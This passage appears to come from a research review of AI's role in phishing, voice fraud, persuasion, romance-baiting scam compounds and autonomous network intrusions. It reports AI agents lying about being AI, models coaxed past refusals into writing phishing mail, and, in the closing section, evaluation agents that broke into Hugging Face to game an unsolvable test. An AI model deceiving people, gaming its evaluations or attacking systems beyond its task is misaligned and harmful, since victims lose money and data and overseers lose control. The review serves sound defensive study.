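Czybik and colleagues also review earlier field trials, which used fixed templates that were not tailored to each recipient. Weinz and colleagues tested emails on 36,699 recipients in several organisations and saw click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. In a trial with 9,129 recipients at a university, Bethany and colleagues found that AI-written emails posing as internal messages could match human ones. These results suggest that AI can replace the human writer of mass phishing emails without making the emails less effective, but it is less settled whether AI can do the same for emails written to one person.

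Click rates from different trials are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the pretext, the story the message tells. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 7,225 undergraduates received imitation phishing emails of eight kinds. On average 13.3% clicked, but 37.3% did when the email threatened their course registration. Choosing a more effective pretext thus made about as much difference as AI personalisation did in Czybik's trial. A 54% click rate among volunteers who received an attractive research offer could fall sharply with another pretext, even if the same AI wrote the email.

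### Text messages and synthetic voices

Text messages leave less room for persuasion, and the evidence on them is thinner. In the pilot study *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024; journal version August 2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues gave each of 25 people 12 messages written for them personally. GPT-4 wrote some, and students under time pressure wrote the others. Participants ranked the messages and marked the point above which they would intend to click. They placed 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of the students' above that point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When asked which messages came from the AI, they did no better than guessing.

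The people who read these messages knew they were judging deceptive texts, and nobody measured how they would respond to a real one. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of how people judge personalised phishing emails, likewise distinguishes a stated intention to click from actually clicking. The human comparison group also consisted of novices. That may be the relevant comparison for an attacker who has no skilled writer, but it cannot show that AI matches a professional.

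Phone calls are harder to automate than messages because the system has to respond at once to questions and refusals. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) reports tests of ViKing, a system that held such calls without a human speaker. Participants played secretaries and were given invented confidential information, which the system tried to get from them. When told only to behave as a professional secretary, 46 of 60 participants (77%) disclosed something sensitive. Fewer did so in later rounds, as participants received more explicit instructions and warnings. Across all rounds, participants flatly refused in about a quarter of the calls, some citing company policy.

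ViKing's results show that 2024 software could keep a conversation going long enough to make the request and often get an answer. They are weaker evidence about real secretaries. A participant who reveals a made-up number harms nobody and doesn't risk losing a job, and may think that being helpful is part of the role. Real employees have more to lose, but they are also busier and aren't expecting a test. The fall in disclosure after warnings is more informative than the 77% figure, because it suggests that an explicit rule gives people a reason to refuse.

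In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can hear that a caller is artificial. They played 22 listeners 16 recordings, each 10 to 15 seconds long. Half used synthetic voices and half human speakers reading the same scam scripts. Listeners identified only 37.5% correctly, which the paper describes as worse than random guessing.

That description is too strong, because listeners could also answer "unsure", which Bhatti and colleagues counted as an error. Someone who answered "unsure" a quarter of the time and guessed at random otherwise would score 37.5%. A better measure is *sensitivity*, which compares how often listeners called a synthetic voice artificial with how often they said the same of a human one. It was close to zero, so the listeners had almost no ability to tell the voices apart. They treated hesitations and emotion as signs of a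 human speaker, but the scripts for both kinds of voice contained the same hesitations. For five of the eight human recordings, the most common answer was "AI".

The sample was small, and the recordings used stock voices, not imitations of someone the listener knew. The recordings also contained no request that a listener could refuse, so the study measured recognition of synthetic voices but not compliance. Even perfect recognition would be a limited defence, because human callers can be fraudulent too and, as some listeners pointed out, banks also use automated voices.

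### Persuasion against debaters and canvassers

Phishing trials mostly test whether people fail to notice that a message is deceptive. An attacker may instead need to persuade someone who is reluctant. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, is the largest comparison. It first appeared in June under a slightly different title and covers four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded.

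In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an unidentified partner who was either a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders were leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The best performers among the selected and professional groups of human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them.

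| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control | Further change achieved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on which group of human persuaders that person belonged to. Forty-three debaters then returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which may have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

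The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they had read was false.

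This result is mixed for an attacker. Few employees will read 300 words per reply from a stranger, and a telephone call limits the AI to the speed of speech. In those settings, the experiment gives no reason to expect the AI to beat a skilled human. But the slowed-down AI still matched coached championship debaters, and an AI that is only as persuasive as a skilled human is still useful to an attacker if it is cheap and can hold many conversations at once. Participants also seemed unable to notice false claims, which helps an attacker who intends to lie.

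The fourth experiment measured participants' actions by letting them decide how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. They first talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

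Most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. An attacker usually needs someone to do something they would otherwise refuse to do, such as open a door, so the 6-point difference is the closer analogy. Even this comparison favors the attacker, because giving a well-known charity up to a pound that one has just received is legal, socially approved and no risk to one's job. An employee asked to hand over a password has to consider a rule, an employer and perhaps a criminal penalty. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that results may differ when the stakes are higher.

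The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. This fading doesn't matter to an attacker who wants one immediate payment. An attacker who needs an insider to keep cooperating would have to renew the persuasion, and a 15-minute chat with a stranger is a poor model for that. A week-long experiment on building trust is a better one.

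### From a click to a compromise

A click alone rarely gives an attacker access to an account. In a typical password theft, the person must also enter the password on a false page, and the attacker must get past any second login check. The account must then give access to something of value, and the attacker must use it before anyone notices. If the attacker wants to install malicious software instead, the person usually has to open a file, and the computer's protections must fail to block it. Czybik and colleagues measured only the click, and Heiding and colleagues list the later steps as future work.

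It would be a mistake to conclude that a 10% click rate is harmless, because an attacker may need only one account. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2.35% of clicks lead to a usable account, the rate borrowed from marketing in the cost model. If recipients behave independently, the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − *p* × 0.0235)ⁿ, where *p* is the click rate and *n* the number of recipients. Applied to the click rates from Czybik's trial, this gives:

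| Kind of email | Click rate | Chance with 100 recipients | Chance with 1,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3.9% | 9% | 60% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% | 21% | 90% |
| Personalised by people | 24.2% | 43% | over 99% |

Under these assumptions, even the generic email has a good chance of success against a large organisation. AI personalisation matters more when there are fewer possible victims. If the attacker needs one particular person, such as the engineer who controls a certain system, even the highest of the three click rates gives a chance of success of about 0.6%.

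Real recipients aren't independent, however, because the first person to report a suspicious email may allow the security team to delete it from everyone else's inbox. A thousand individually written messages are harder to delete this way than a thousand copies of one. This advantage of AI, which none of these trials measured, may be more important than its higher click rate.

It is also hard to say which way the use of volunteers skews the results. The 2024 participants may have clicked more readily because they expected marketing emails from the study, while the older volunteers may have been more careful than usual. Czybik's recipients were closer to ordinary staff, but universities expect messages from strangers. The click rate in a bank's payments department could be much lower, and one success there could be worth much more.

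### Filters, rules and call-backs

Language models can also detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It recognised 97.25% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. It caught every phishing email written by experts but only 81% of the ordinary ones from public collections. Models did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its purpose was.

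Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Zero false alarms in 18 emails is compatible with a true rate of about 15%, which would make a filter unusable in a company that receives thousands of messages a day. Around 300 of the 363 phishing emails came from the researchers' own tool, so the test is also weak evidence about attackers who write differently. Heiding and Lermen are more pessimistic about filters in general, because a malicious email can be word for word the same as a legitimate one, attackers can test their drafts on the same models that defenders use, and hidden text in an email can mislead the model that reads it.

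They put more trust in cryptographic proof of who sent a message, which doesn't depend on how convincing the text is. Such proof would expose an outsider posing as a colleague, but not a stranger using an invented name or an intruder who has taken over the colleague's account.

AI developers can also train their models to refuse such work. When Heiding and Lermen asked six leading models of 2025 for phishing emails aimed at older people, Claude and GPT-5 complied least often. For each of the other four, at least one way of asking worked at least 70% of the time. Refusals matter less if an attacker can run a freely available model on a private computer, as Czybik and colleagues did.

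Awareness training has a mixed record. Heiding and colleagues (2026) argue that it is unlikely to protect people sufficiently, because staff pay little attention to it, forget it and receive outdated examples. In the synthetic-voice study, listeners who had attended such programmes still misjudged an average of 9.6 of the 16 recordings. Czybik and colleagues want training to include personalised messages, but they don't rely on training alone. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that contributed to their study, says organisations should also assume that some accounts will eventually be compromised and limit the damage.

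Payments and password resets allow a stricter rule. In a *call-back check*, an employee who receives a sensitive request must confirm it through a separate channel, for example by ringing the supposed sender on a number from the company directory. The employee doesn't have to judge whether a voice or face is real. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) discusses a case from Hong Kong in January 2024 in which an employee transferred about $25 million after a video conference where all the apparent colleagues were recorded fakes. There is no record that the employee tried to confirm the request through another channel. Interrupting the meeting to do so would have seemed rude, which is a reason to make the check compulsory.

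Ashraf predicts that attackers will adapt by intercepting the return call and answering it in a cloned voice, but does not test this hypothesis or measure how many frauds call-backs prevent. To intercept the call, an attacker would need control over the phone line or the company's directory, and a more persuasive AI does not provide either. Calling a colleague about every link would also take too long, so call-backs protect payments and password resets but do little to prevent the first click on a malicious link.

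## What scam workers report, and a week-long test of trust

Winning someone's trust over days or weeks takes far more labour than writing an email, and criminal groups in Southeast Asia keep very large workforces to do it. In a *romance-baiting scam*, a stranger courts or befriends someone online and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Many people call this "pig butchering", but some researchers avoid the name because it dehumanises victims.

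Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, examined whether AI could take over this labour. They interviewed people who had worked in the scams, and then tested an AI agent on the trust-building itself. They divide the scam into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker:

- *First contact.* Workers message large numbers of strangers, often by pretending to have the wrong number. They ask about work, family and investments, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply.
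- *Trust-building.* For weeks or months, a worker plays an invented person who is usually attractive and well off. The worker writes often, takes an interest in the target's life and gradually mentions successful investments.
- *Financial extraction.* A senior member of the gang takes over and persuades the target to deposit money on a trading site that the gang controls. The site shows false profits and often allows small withdrawals at first. Later the gang invents fees or faults to extract more, until the target runs out of money or gives up.

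The worker who sends the messages is an accomplice, usually a knowing one, and a team leader acts as the handler. Many of these workers are also victims, because traffickers lured them with false job offers and the gangs use debt and violence to keep them from leaving.

### Interviews with people from the compounds

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in the scam operations. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 were more senior, such as team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts in the field, and accepted only people who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part. They also interviewed five scam victims from a Chinese support group.

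For safety, the interviewers took detailed notes instead of recording. Two researchers independently sorted a shared set of interviews by theme and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The interviewees were not a random sample. People who stayed in the compounds by choice have less reason to approach a charity, so the interviews may represent coerced workers better than willing ones.

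The most detailed staffing figures come from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. Gressel and colleagues reconstructed its organisation from interviewees' accounts, including floor plans that survivors drew, and personnel staff confirmed the numbers. About 260 people, or roughly 87%, worked on first contact and trust-building, while the other 40 or so handled extraction, strategy, money laundering and technical systems.

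| Work | Who did it | What interviewees reported about AI |
|---|---|---|
| First contact and screening | Low-level workers | Some gangs sent greetings automatically |
| Trust-building by text | Low-level workers | Chatbots translated, polished and drafted messages, which workers copied and sent |
| Occasional video calls | A worker or a stand-in | Software replaced the caller's face with the invented person's |
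| Financial extraction | Senior specialists | Too important to hand to automation |
| Fake platforms and money laundering | Upper management and technical staff | Too important to hand to automation |

The paper's abstract presents the 87% as a share of "scam labor" in general, which data from one division cannot establish. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in four countries, ranging from purpose-built complexes to converted casinos and apartment blocks, and the proportions may differ between sites. The evidence for the handover to senior staff is broader. According to the main text, all 145 interviewees reported it, while the appendix counts 127 who reported systematic handovers, and by either count the practice is common.

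### How far AI had already taken over

From late 2024 the researchers asked specifically about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Managers who feared government surveillance told workers to avoid Chinese models. At least three-quarters of the 34 described using language models to translate, adjust the tone of a message or draft a reply from the chat history. One worker said they spoke no English and relied on ChatGPT to write it. A team of men who posed as soldiers used face-swapping software to share a single persona on video calls.

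In this arrangement, the AI system partly replaces the worker, doing much of the writing while the worker passes text between the chatbot and the target. Fewer than 35% described attempts to go further, such as having one worker use AI to answer several targets at once. Gressel and colleagues heard of gangs automating first contact, but of none that had fully automated trust-building or the whole scam.

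Interviewees said cost was the main obstacle to replacing workers with AI, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paid access to the models. This may change as the price of using models falls. But compounds also make money from captive workers by charging them inflated prices for basic amenities and demanding ransoms. One interviewee's family paid $40,000 to get the interviewee out of Myanmar. A gang that replaced its workers would lose this income, though it would also save the expense of housing and guarding them.

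### Why senior people keep the last stage

Extraction is short compared with the weeks of preparation, but a mistake can waste all that work. Interviewees said gangs therefore reserve it for their most skilled people, who have to improvise, judge the target's emotions and answer objections immediately. Senior staff also run the fake trading sites, fabricate transactions and launder the proceeds. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep control of extraction even if AI takes over the earlier stages. In their abstract, however, they suggest that the scams "may be amenable to full-scale LLM automation", which is hard to reconcile with that expectation.

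The evidence for the human role in extraction is weaker than it looks, because most interviewees lost contact with the target at the handover. One former worker said, "I do not know how they cheat the money". Some senior interviewees had done extraction and could describe it from experience, but only 30 interviewees were senior.

Some of their reasons are also likely to hold longer than others. Answering objections is a conversational skill, and AI systems have already matched skilled humans at persuasion in brief text chats. A gang's reluctance to trust an unproven system with its most valuable targets could fade after a few successful trials. Laundering depends on accounts and on people such as money mules, who lend theirs, and a more persuasive chatbot would not remove the need for either.

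The Independent Singapore's *As scam syndicates turn to AI, Southeast Asian workers—and crackdown efforts* (2025) quotes Ling Li, one of Gressel's co-authors, as saying that language models may eventually replace the later steps too. This is a forecast, and the interviews contain no case of this happening.

### A week with a person and an AI agent

Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers for the experiment from the first author's university community and related networks. Thirty-two people enrolled and 22 finished (14 women and eight men from 12 countries). The other ten withdrew because they lacked time or interest. The researchers told participants that the study was about forming relationships online and that they would talk to two people, but one of the two was an AI agent.

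Participants texted with each partner on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. The conversations were friendly, not romantic. Both partners followed a plan, based on scammers' manuals, that moved from small talk to more personal subjects.

The human partners came from the same university, had six hours of training over two days, and chatted with participants as part of their regular work. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write messages and GPT-4o to summarise earlier conversations. Its software made it reply at a human pace and restart a conversation after a long silence. Neither model is close to the strongest available in late 2026.

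At the end of the week, before learning that one partner was an AI, participants rated statements about each partner on a five-point scale. The statements came from established questionnaires on reliability, emotional trust, trust in online conversation and feelings of connection. For example, participants rated whether they could talk freely to the partner and whether the chats had made them feel less lonely. The researchers averaged the ratings into an overall trust score.

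The agent scored higher overall (p = 0.007). If participants had trusted both partners equally, a difference at least this large would appear by chance in about seven of 1,000 experiments. The gap was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and connection (p = 0.020). The agent also scored higher for reliability (p = 0.076) and online trust (p = 0.085), but these differences were not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The experiment gives better evidence that people found the agent warm and attentive than that they found it dependable.

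Participants sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the agent. Gressel and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the agent kept seeking meaningful conversation. Participants praised it as a good listener, and one described its company as "almost addictive".

### The request on the last day

On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten of the 22 participants (46%) complied with the agent, and about four (18%) complied with the human partner. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report no statistical test for it.

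Every participant received both requests, so the strength of the result depends on how many people agreed to both. If the four who complied with the human also complied with the agent, the standard exact test for paired answers gives p ≈ 0.03. If none of them did, it gives p ≈ 0.18, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The overlap is unknown, so it is safer to treat the compliance result as suggestive.

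The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app, while the agent recommended a productivity app that it claimed to have helped improve. The agent had also begun mentioning its app two days earlier. Some participants may have wanted to help a friend with their work, or had more use for a productivity app. A fairer comparison would have had each partner recommend the puzzle app to some participants and the productivity app to others, with both partners using the same story.

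The 46% figure also cannot be used to estimate how many people would hand over their savings, because the app was free and safe, and the partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave participants a university's assurance that they were respectable. Participants had also agreed to keep talking for a week, whereas many real targets stop replying after the first few messages. These conditions probably raised trust and compliance, but they applied to both partners and so did not necessarily favour the agent. They also prevent the experiment from showing how well an AI system handles first contact.

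The request was somewhat closer to what a real attack on a company would involve. An employee who installs a program on an online friend's recommendation may let an intruder in without sending any money. But the participants didn't have to break a workplace rule or risk their jobs.

Gressel and colleagues suggest that real scammers would do better than the human partners in their experiment, because real scammers have months of practice and face punishment if they fail. But compounds use scripts so that inexperienced people can start quickly, and their workers divide their attention among many targets. The experiment compares an AI agent with briefly trained people following a similar plan, who are a reasonable stand-in for new workers. It does not compare the agent with the senior specialists who take the money.

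### Suspicion, denial and filters

After completing the trust ratings, participants learned that one partner was an AI system and had to say which. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mostly to hindsight, because nearly all the participants who had felt doubts during the week had concluded that the agent was human. Knowing that one partner was an AI system also let participants decide by comparing the two. A scam victim usually has neither such a warning nor a known human for comparison, so this result does not mean that victims would spot an AI system by themselves.

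Asking an agent directly whether it is an AI is little help. When participants asked, the agent denied it, and they generally accepted an everyday excuse. In a separate test, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the agent's instructions and put five such questions to each model 20 times, and none ever admitted to being an AI.

Automatic filters did no better. Gressel and colleagues ran three filters, from Meta, OpenAI and Google, on 250 invented week-long romance-baiting conversations. The filters flagged between 1.6% and 18.8% of the conversations, but only because they misclassified harmless messages. Meta's filter had detected 97.6% of invented tax scams, where threats and urgency are explicit. The first two stages of romance-baiting are mostly friendly talk, so each message may be unobjectionable on its own.

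The detection rate of zero is less surprising than it sounds because the invented conversations ended before anyone asked for money, and two of the three filters look for toxic language, not fraud. Gressel and colleagues propose checking whole conversations for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by a turn to investments, but they did not test such a filter.

### Staffing in 2026

No published headcount tracks the same compounds from year to year, so the evidence on whether AI has reduced their staff is indirect, and most of it points to continued hiring. According to The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026), the UN migration agency reported a sharp rise in trafficking into the centres, which employ up to 300,000 people across Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. The Brussels Times' *EU, UN raise alarm as human trafficking fuels $37b cyber scam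 profits* cites UN estimates of more than 300,000 people forced into cybercrime in Southeast Asia. The two figures may share an origin, and neither is broken down by type of work. Trafficking could also rise because gangs need to replace workers who escaped or were freed by police.

Recruitment is more informative. According to Associated Press' *International criminal groups use technology to expand in and beyond Asia* (2026), a July 2026 report by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) describes gangs using AI translation to reach victims in many languages at once. Yet The Straits Times' *Crime gangs snare more than $88 billion in scams in Asia-Pacific* cites the same report as showing that recruitment advertisements sought people who speak German, Polish, Dutch and several other European languages. If translation software had made language skills unnecessary, gangs would have little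 reason to advertise for them. They may want native speakers to make phone calls or to check what the software writes, but the coverage does not settle which.

AI appears to have increased how much each worker can do. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, and records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 in a month, using software built on American AI models. His supervisors gave him four days to make each person fall in love. If other compounds work at this speed, the seven days of the Gressel experiment are long enough to represent trust-building, but they don't cover the months that some scams last.

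Former workers told the same investigation that AI had reduced the training new recruits needed, according to IBTimes UK's *'Everyone Is a Robot There', Criminals Use ChatGPT, Gemini and Starlink*, but the compounds still relied on human operators. Using AI for part of each worker's job may not reduce the number of workers, because a gang that earns more from each one may prefer to expand, particularly when AI also makes workers easier to find. In The Straits Times' *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims*, an Interpol analyst says that gangs can now produce a realistic job advertisement within seconds, without the mistakes that used to warn applicants.

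Gressel and colleagues had expected police raids to push gangs towards AI, because gangs using software would not need dormitories for workers. So far, according to the UNODC report, gangs have responded by moving from countries such as Myanmar and Laos to East Timor, Pacific island states and parts of Africa. UNODC predicts that they will adopt AI agents that find and manipulate victims more autonomously. Stephanie Baroud of Interpol told The Independent Singapore that AI would reshape trafficking, but that nobody could say it would end trafficking.

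If gangs replace their chat workers with AI, investigators will lose a source of information. Ling Li points out that workers sometimes pass intelligence to rescuers. Gressel's interviews and Koorimannil's records both came from people who got out of the compounds. A gang with only a few well-paid senior members would have far fewer people with a reason to talk.

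## Network intrusions run by AI: tests and real cases

AI has helped workers in the scam compounds without replacing many of them. AI systems can take over more of the work of a network operator, who doesn't have to charm or reassure anyone. By 2026 they were doing so in tests, and apparently in real intrusions too.

### From partial attacks to complete ones

As recently as 2025, language models needed a lot of help to attack a network of several machines. *Incalmo* (2025), a Carnegie Mellon University study, used 40 simulated networks and found that leading models were largely unable to complete an attack, even with the best techniques then available. The researchers then added a layer of software that translated the model's general choices of action into detailed commands. With this layer, the system reached the critical assets in 37 of the 40 networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54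 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also replicated the 2017 breach of Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, which exposed the personal data of 147 million Americans. According to Ynetnews' *AI models can orchestrate sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, study finds*, an AI model planned the attack, got in through the same known flaw the real intruders had used, and extracted the data, while writing hardly any code. People had designed the system of helper agents that turned the model's plans into working commands, so "without human help" is accurate only for the run itself.

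A year later, a model could complete a long attack with a simpler setup. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which imitates a corporate network. The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database in 32 steps, which include reconnaissance, stealing passwords and moving between machines. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), AISI used a standard agent design with common penetration-testing software (tools for authorised break-ins) and some other security tools.

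In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May, a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

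Ten attempts are too few to rank these models reliably. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as large as the observed one (three versus six successes) would still appear by chance in about 37% of such comparisons. A better sign of progress is that the later version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

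A chain of 32 steps also magnifies small differences in reliability. If every step were equally hard and the agent had one try at each, an agent that succeeded at 90% of steps would finish the chain about 3% of the time. It would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of the time, and at 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty and agents can retry, so these figures only illustrate how a model can go from almost never finishing to finishing often without a large change in skill.

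AISI's shorter tests also show rapid improvement. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt, so these tasks are now too easy to measure the limit of its ability.

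More than one company's models have this ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. It also describes Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, as only a modest improvement on such tests.

### What the range supplied and left out

AISI told the agent what to attack and gave it a starting point inside the network, so the test starts after the point where a real intruder may need to deceive an employee or get help from an insider. Of the five steps in the hypothetical theft of design files, the test covers moving through the network and removing data, which are mostly the operator's work. It doesn't cover researching staff, getting into the network or collecting the money.

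The simulated company had no security team looking for intruders and lacked defensive software that real companies often have. The agent also faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the range did not test whether it could judge when to wait or abandon a promising route to avoid detection, as a human operator in a real network must. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access.

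The absence of defenders matters because it lets an agent keep trying. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time and can start afresh after each failure has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. If the company notices the first failure and closes the way in, its chance stays at 30%.

The range had no ordinary employees either, so nobody could notice a strange login, but the agent also had nobody to trick. Everything in the range was on a connected network, with no locked rooms, so a high score is no evidence about air-gapped targets.

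AISI's results may be too low because it capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the models were still improving as they approached the cap. An attacker with more money could let an agent run for longer. AISI is building ranges with active monitoring and incident response, which would show whether longer runs also help against a company that is actively defending its network.

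### Five reported cases

Five published accounts show what has happened outside such ranges, although they differ greatly in what they document.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected in September 2025. Anthropic calls the group responsible GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state, while MITRE uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus". The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

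In the second account, a novice allegedly breached 14 companies with Claude Code and OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 of his agent sessions from a server he had taken over.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack, "end to end", to an autonomous system of agents. The agents turned out to belong to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking skills.

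The two most recent accounts come from companies that sell security products. In October 2026, Symantec described a captured attack agent (summarised in Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). In November, Acronis' *BOSSAI* described a single operator in Taiwan who ran 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries.

| Case | Who set the goal | What people did during the attack | Way in | Main source |
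|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Operators, who named the targets | Approved each move to a more serious stage | Software flaws, then stolen passwords | The developer of the AI model |
| Novice | One man | Typed short, vague instructions | Exposed services and software flaws | Researchers with his session logs |
| Hugging Face | Evaluators set a test; nobody ordered an attack | Nobody directed it | Exposed credentials and software flaws | The victim, the AI developer and outside reviewers |
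| Symantec's captured agent | Whoever deploys it | Nothing, by design | Flaws in common web software, by design | A security company |
| BOSSAI | One operator | Left the agents largely alone | Scans for software flaws | A security company |

### Who chose the goal and the targets

GTG-1002's operators started each campaign by entering a target. This comes closest to the third level on Saito and colleagues' proposed scale of how much a human decides at launch, where a person names the target and leaves the method open. The novice's instructions belong at about the same level. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* gives "recon this" as an example of how he wrote them.

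BOSSAI's operator left more decisions to the agents, including some choices between targets, and told them not to disturb the operator. Acronis found that, as a result, the agents skipped potentially lucrative targets, including a Honduran military base, because they classed them as out of scope. This degree of delegation is closer to the fourth level, at which a person sets only a scope. It worked against the attacker, who may never have known which targets the agents had rejected.

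The instructions that Symantec captured were for the agent to scan the internet for its own victims. People still decided that it should steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency on victims' computers, but they would not have needed to know who the victims were.

The Hugging Face attack is different because nobody had asked for an attack on a real company. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI staff were running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must find and exploit a flaw in a given piece of software. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have not been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. The agents taking the test began to exchange messages on an improvised board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the unsolved ones. They searched for another way to pass and turned to Hugging Face, which they inferred might hold material related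 to the test.

The investigators disagree about what the agents were looking for. Hugging Face believes they meant to steal the solutions, according to the forensic account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, and OpenAI also describes a search for answers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI testing organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research, conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Their explanation has better support because they had access to the agents' messages and written reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the agents' aim from recovered actions.

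On either account, the evaluators gave the agents the goal of passing a test, but the agents chose the victim. This is close to Krook's concern that when software exceeds its user's instructions, there may be nobody to convict, although these agents hired no one.

### Anthropic's estimate of 80 to 90 percent

Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of GTG-1002's "tactical" work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. The human operators approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to reach further systems, and the final choice of data to take. AI News reports four to six such decisions per campaign, but that figure does not appear in Anthropic's full report.

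The estimate depends on what is counted, which Anthropic doesn't specify. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. The human share of the working time was therefore between about 1% and 14%. That share would be far smaller if measured by individual commands, since the system carried out several operations a second at its peak, and close to 100% if measured by decisions to move to a more serious stage.

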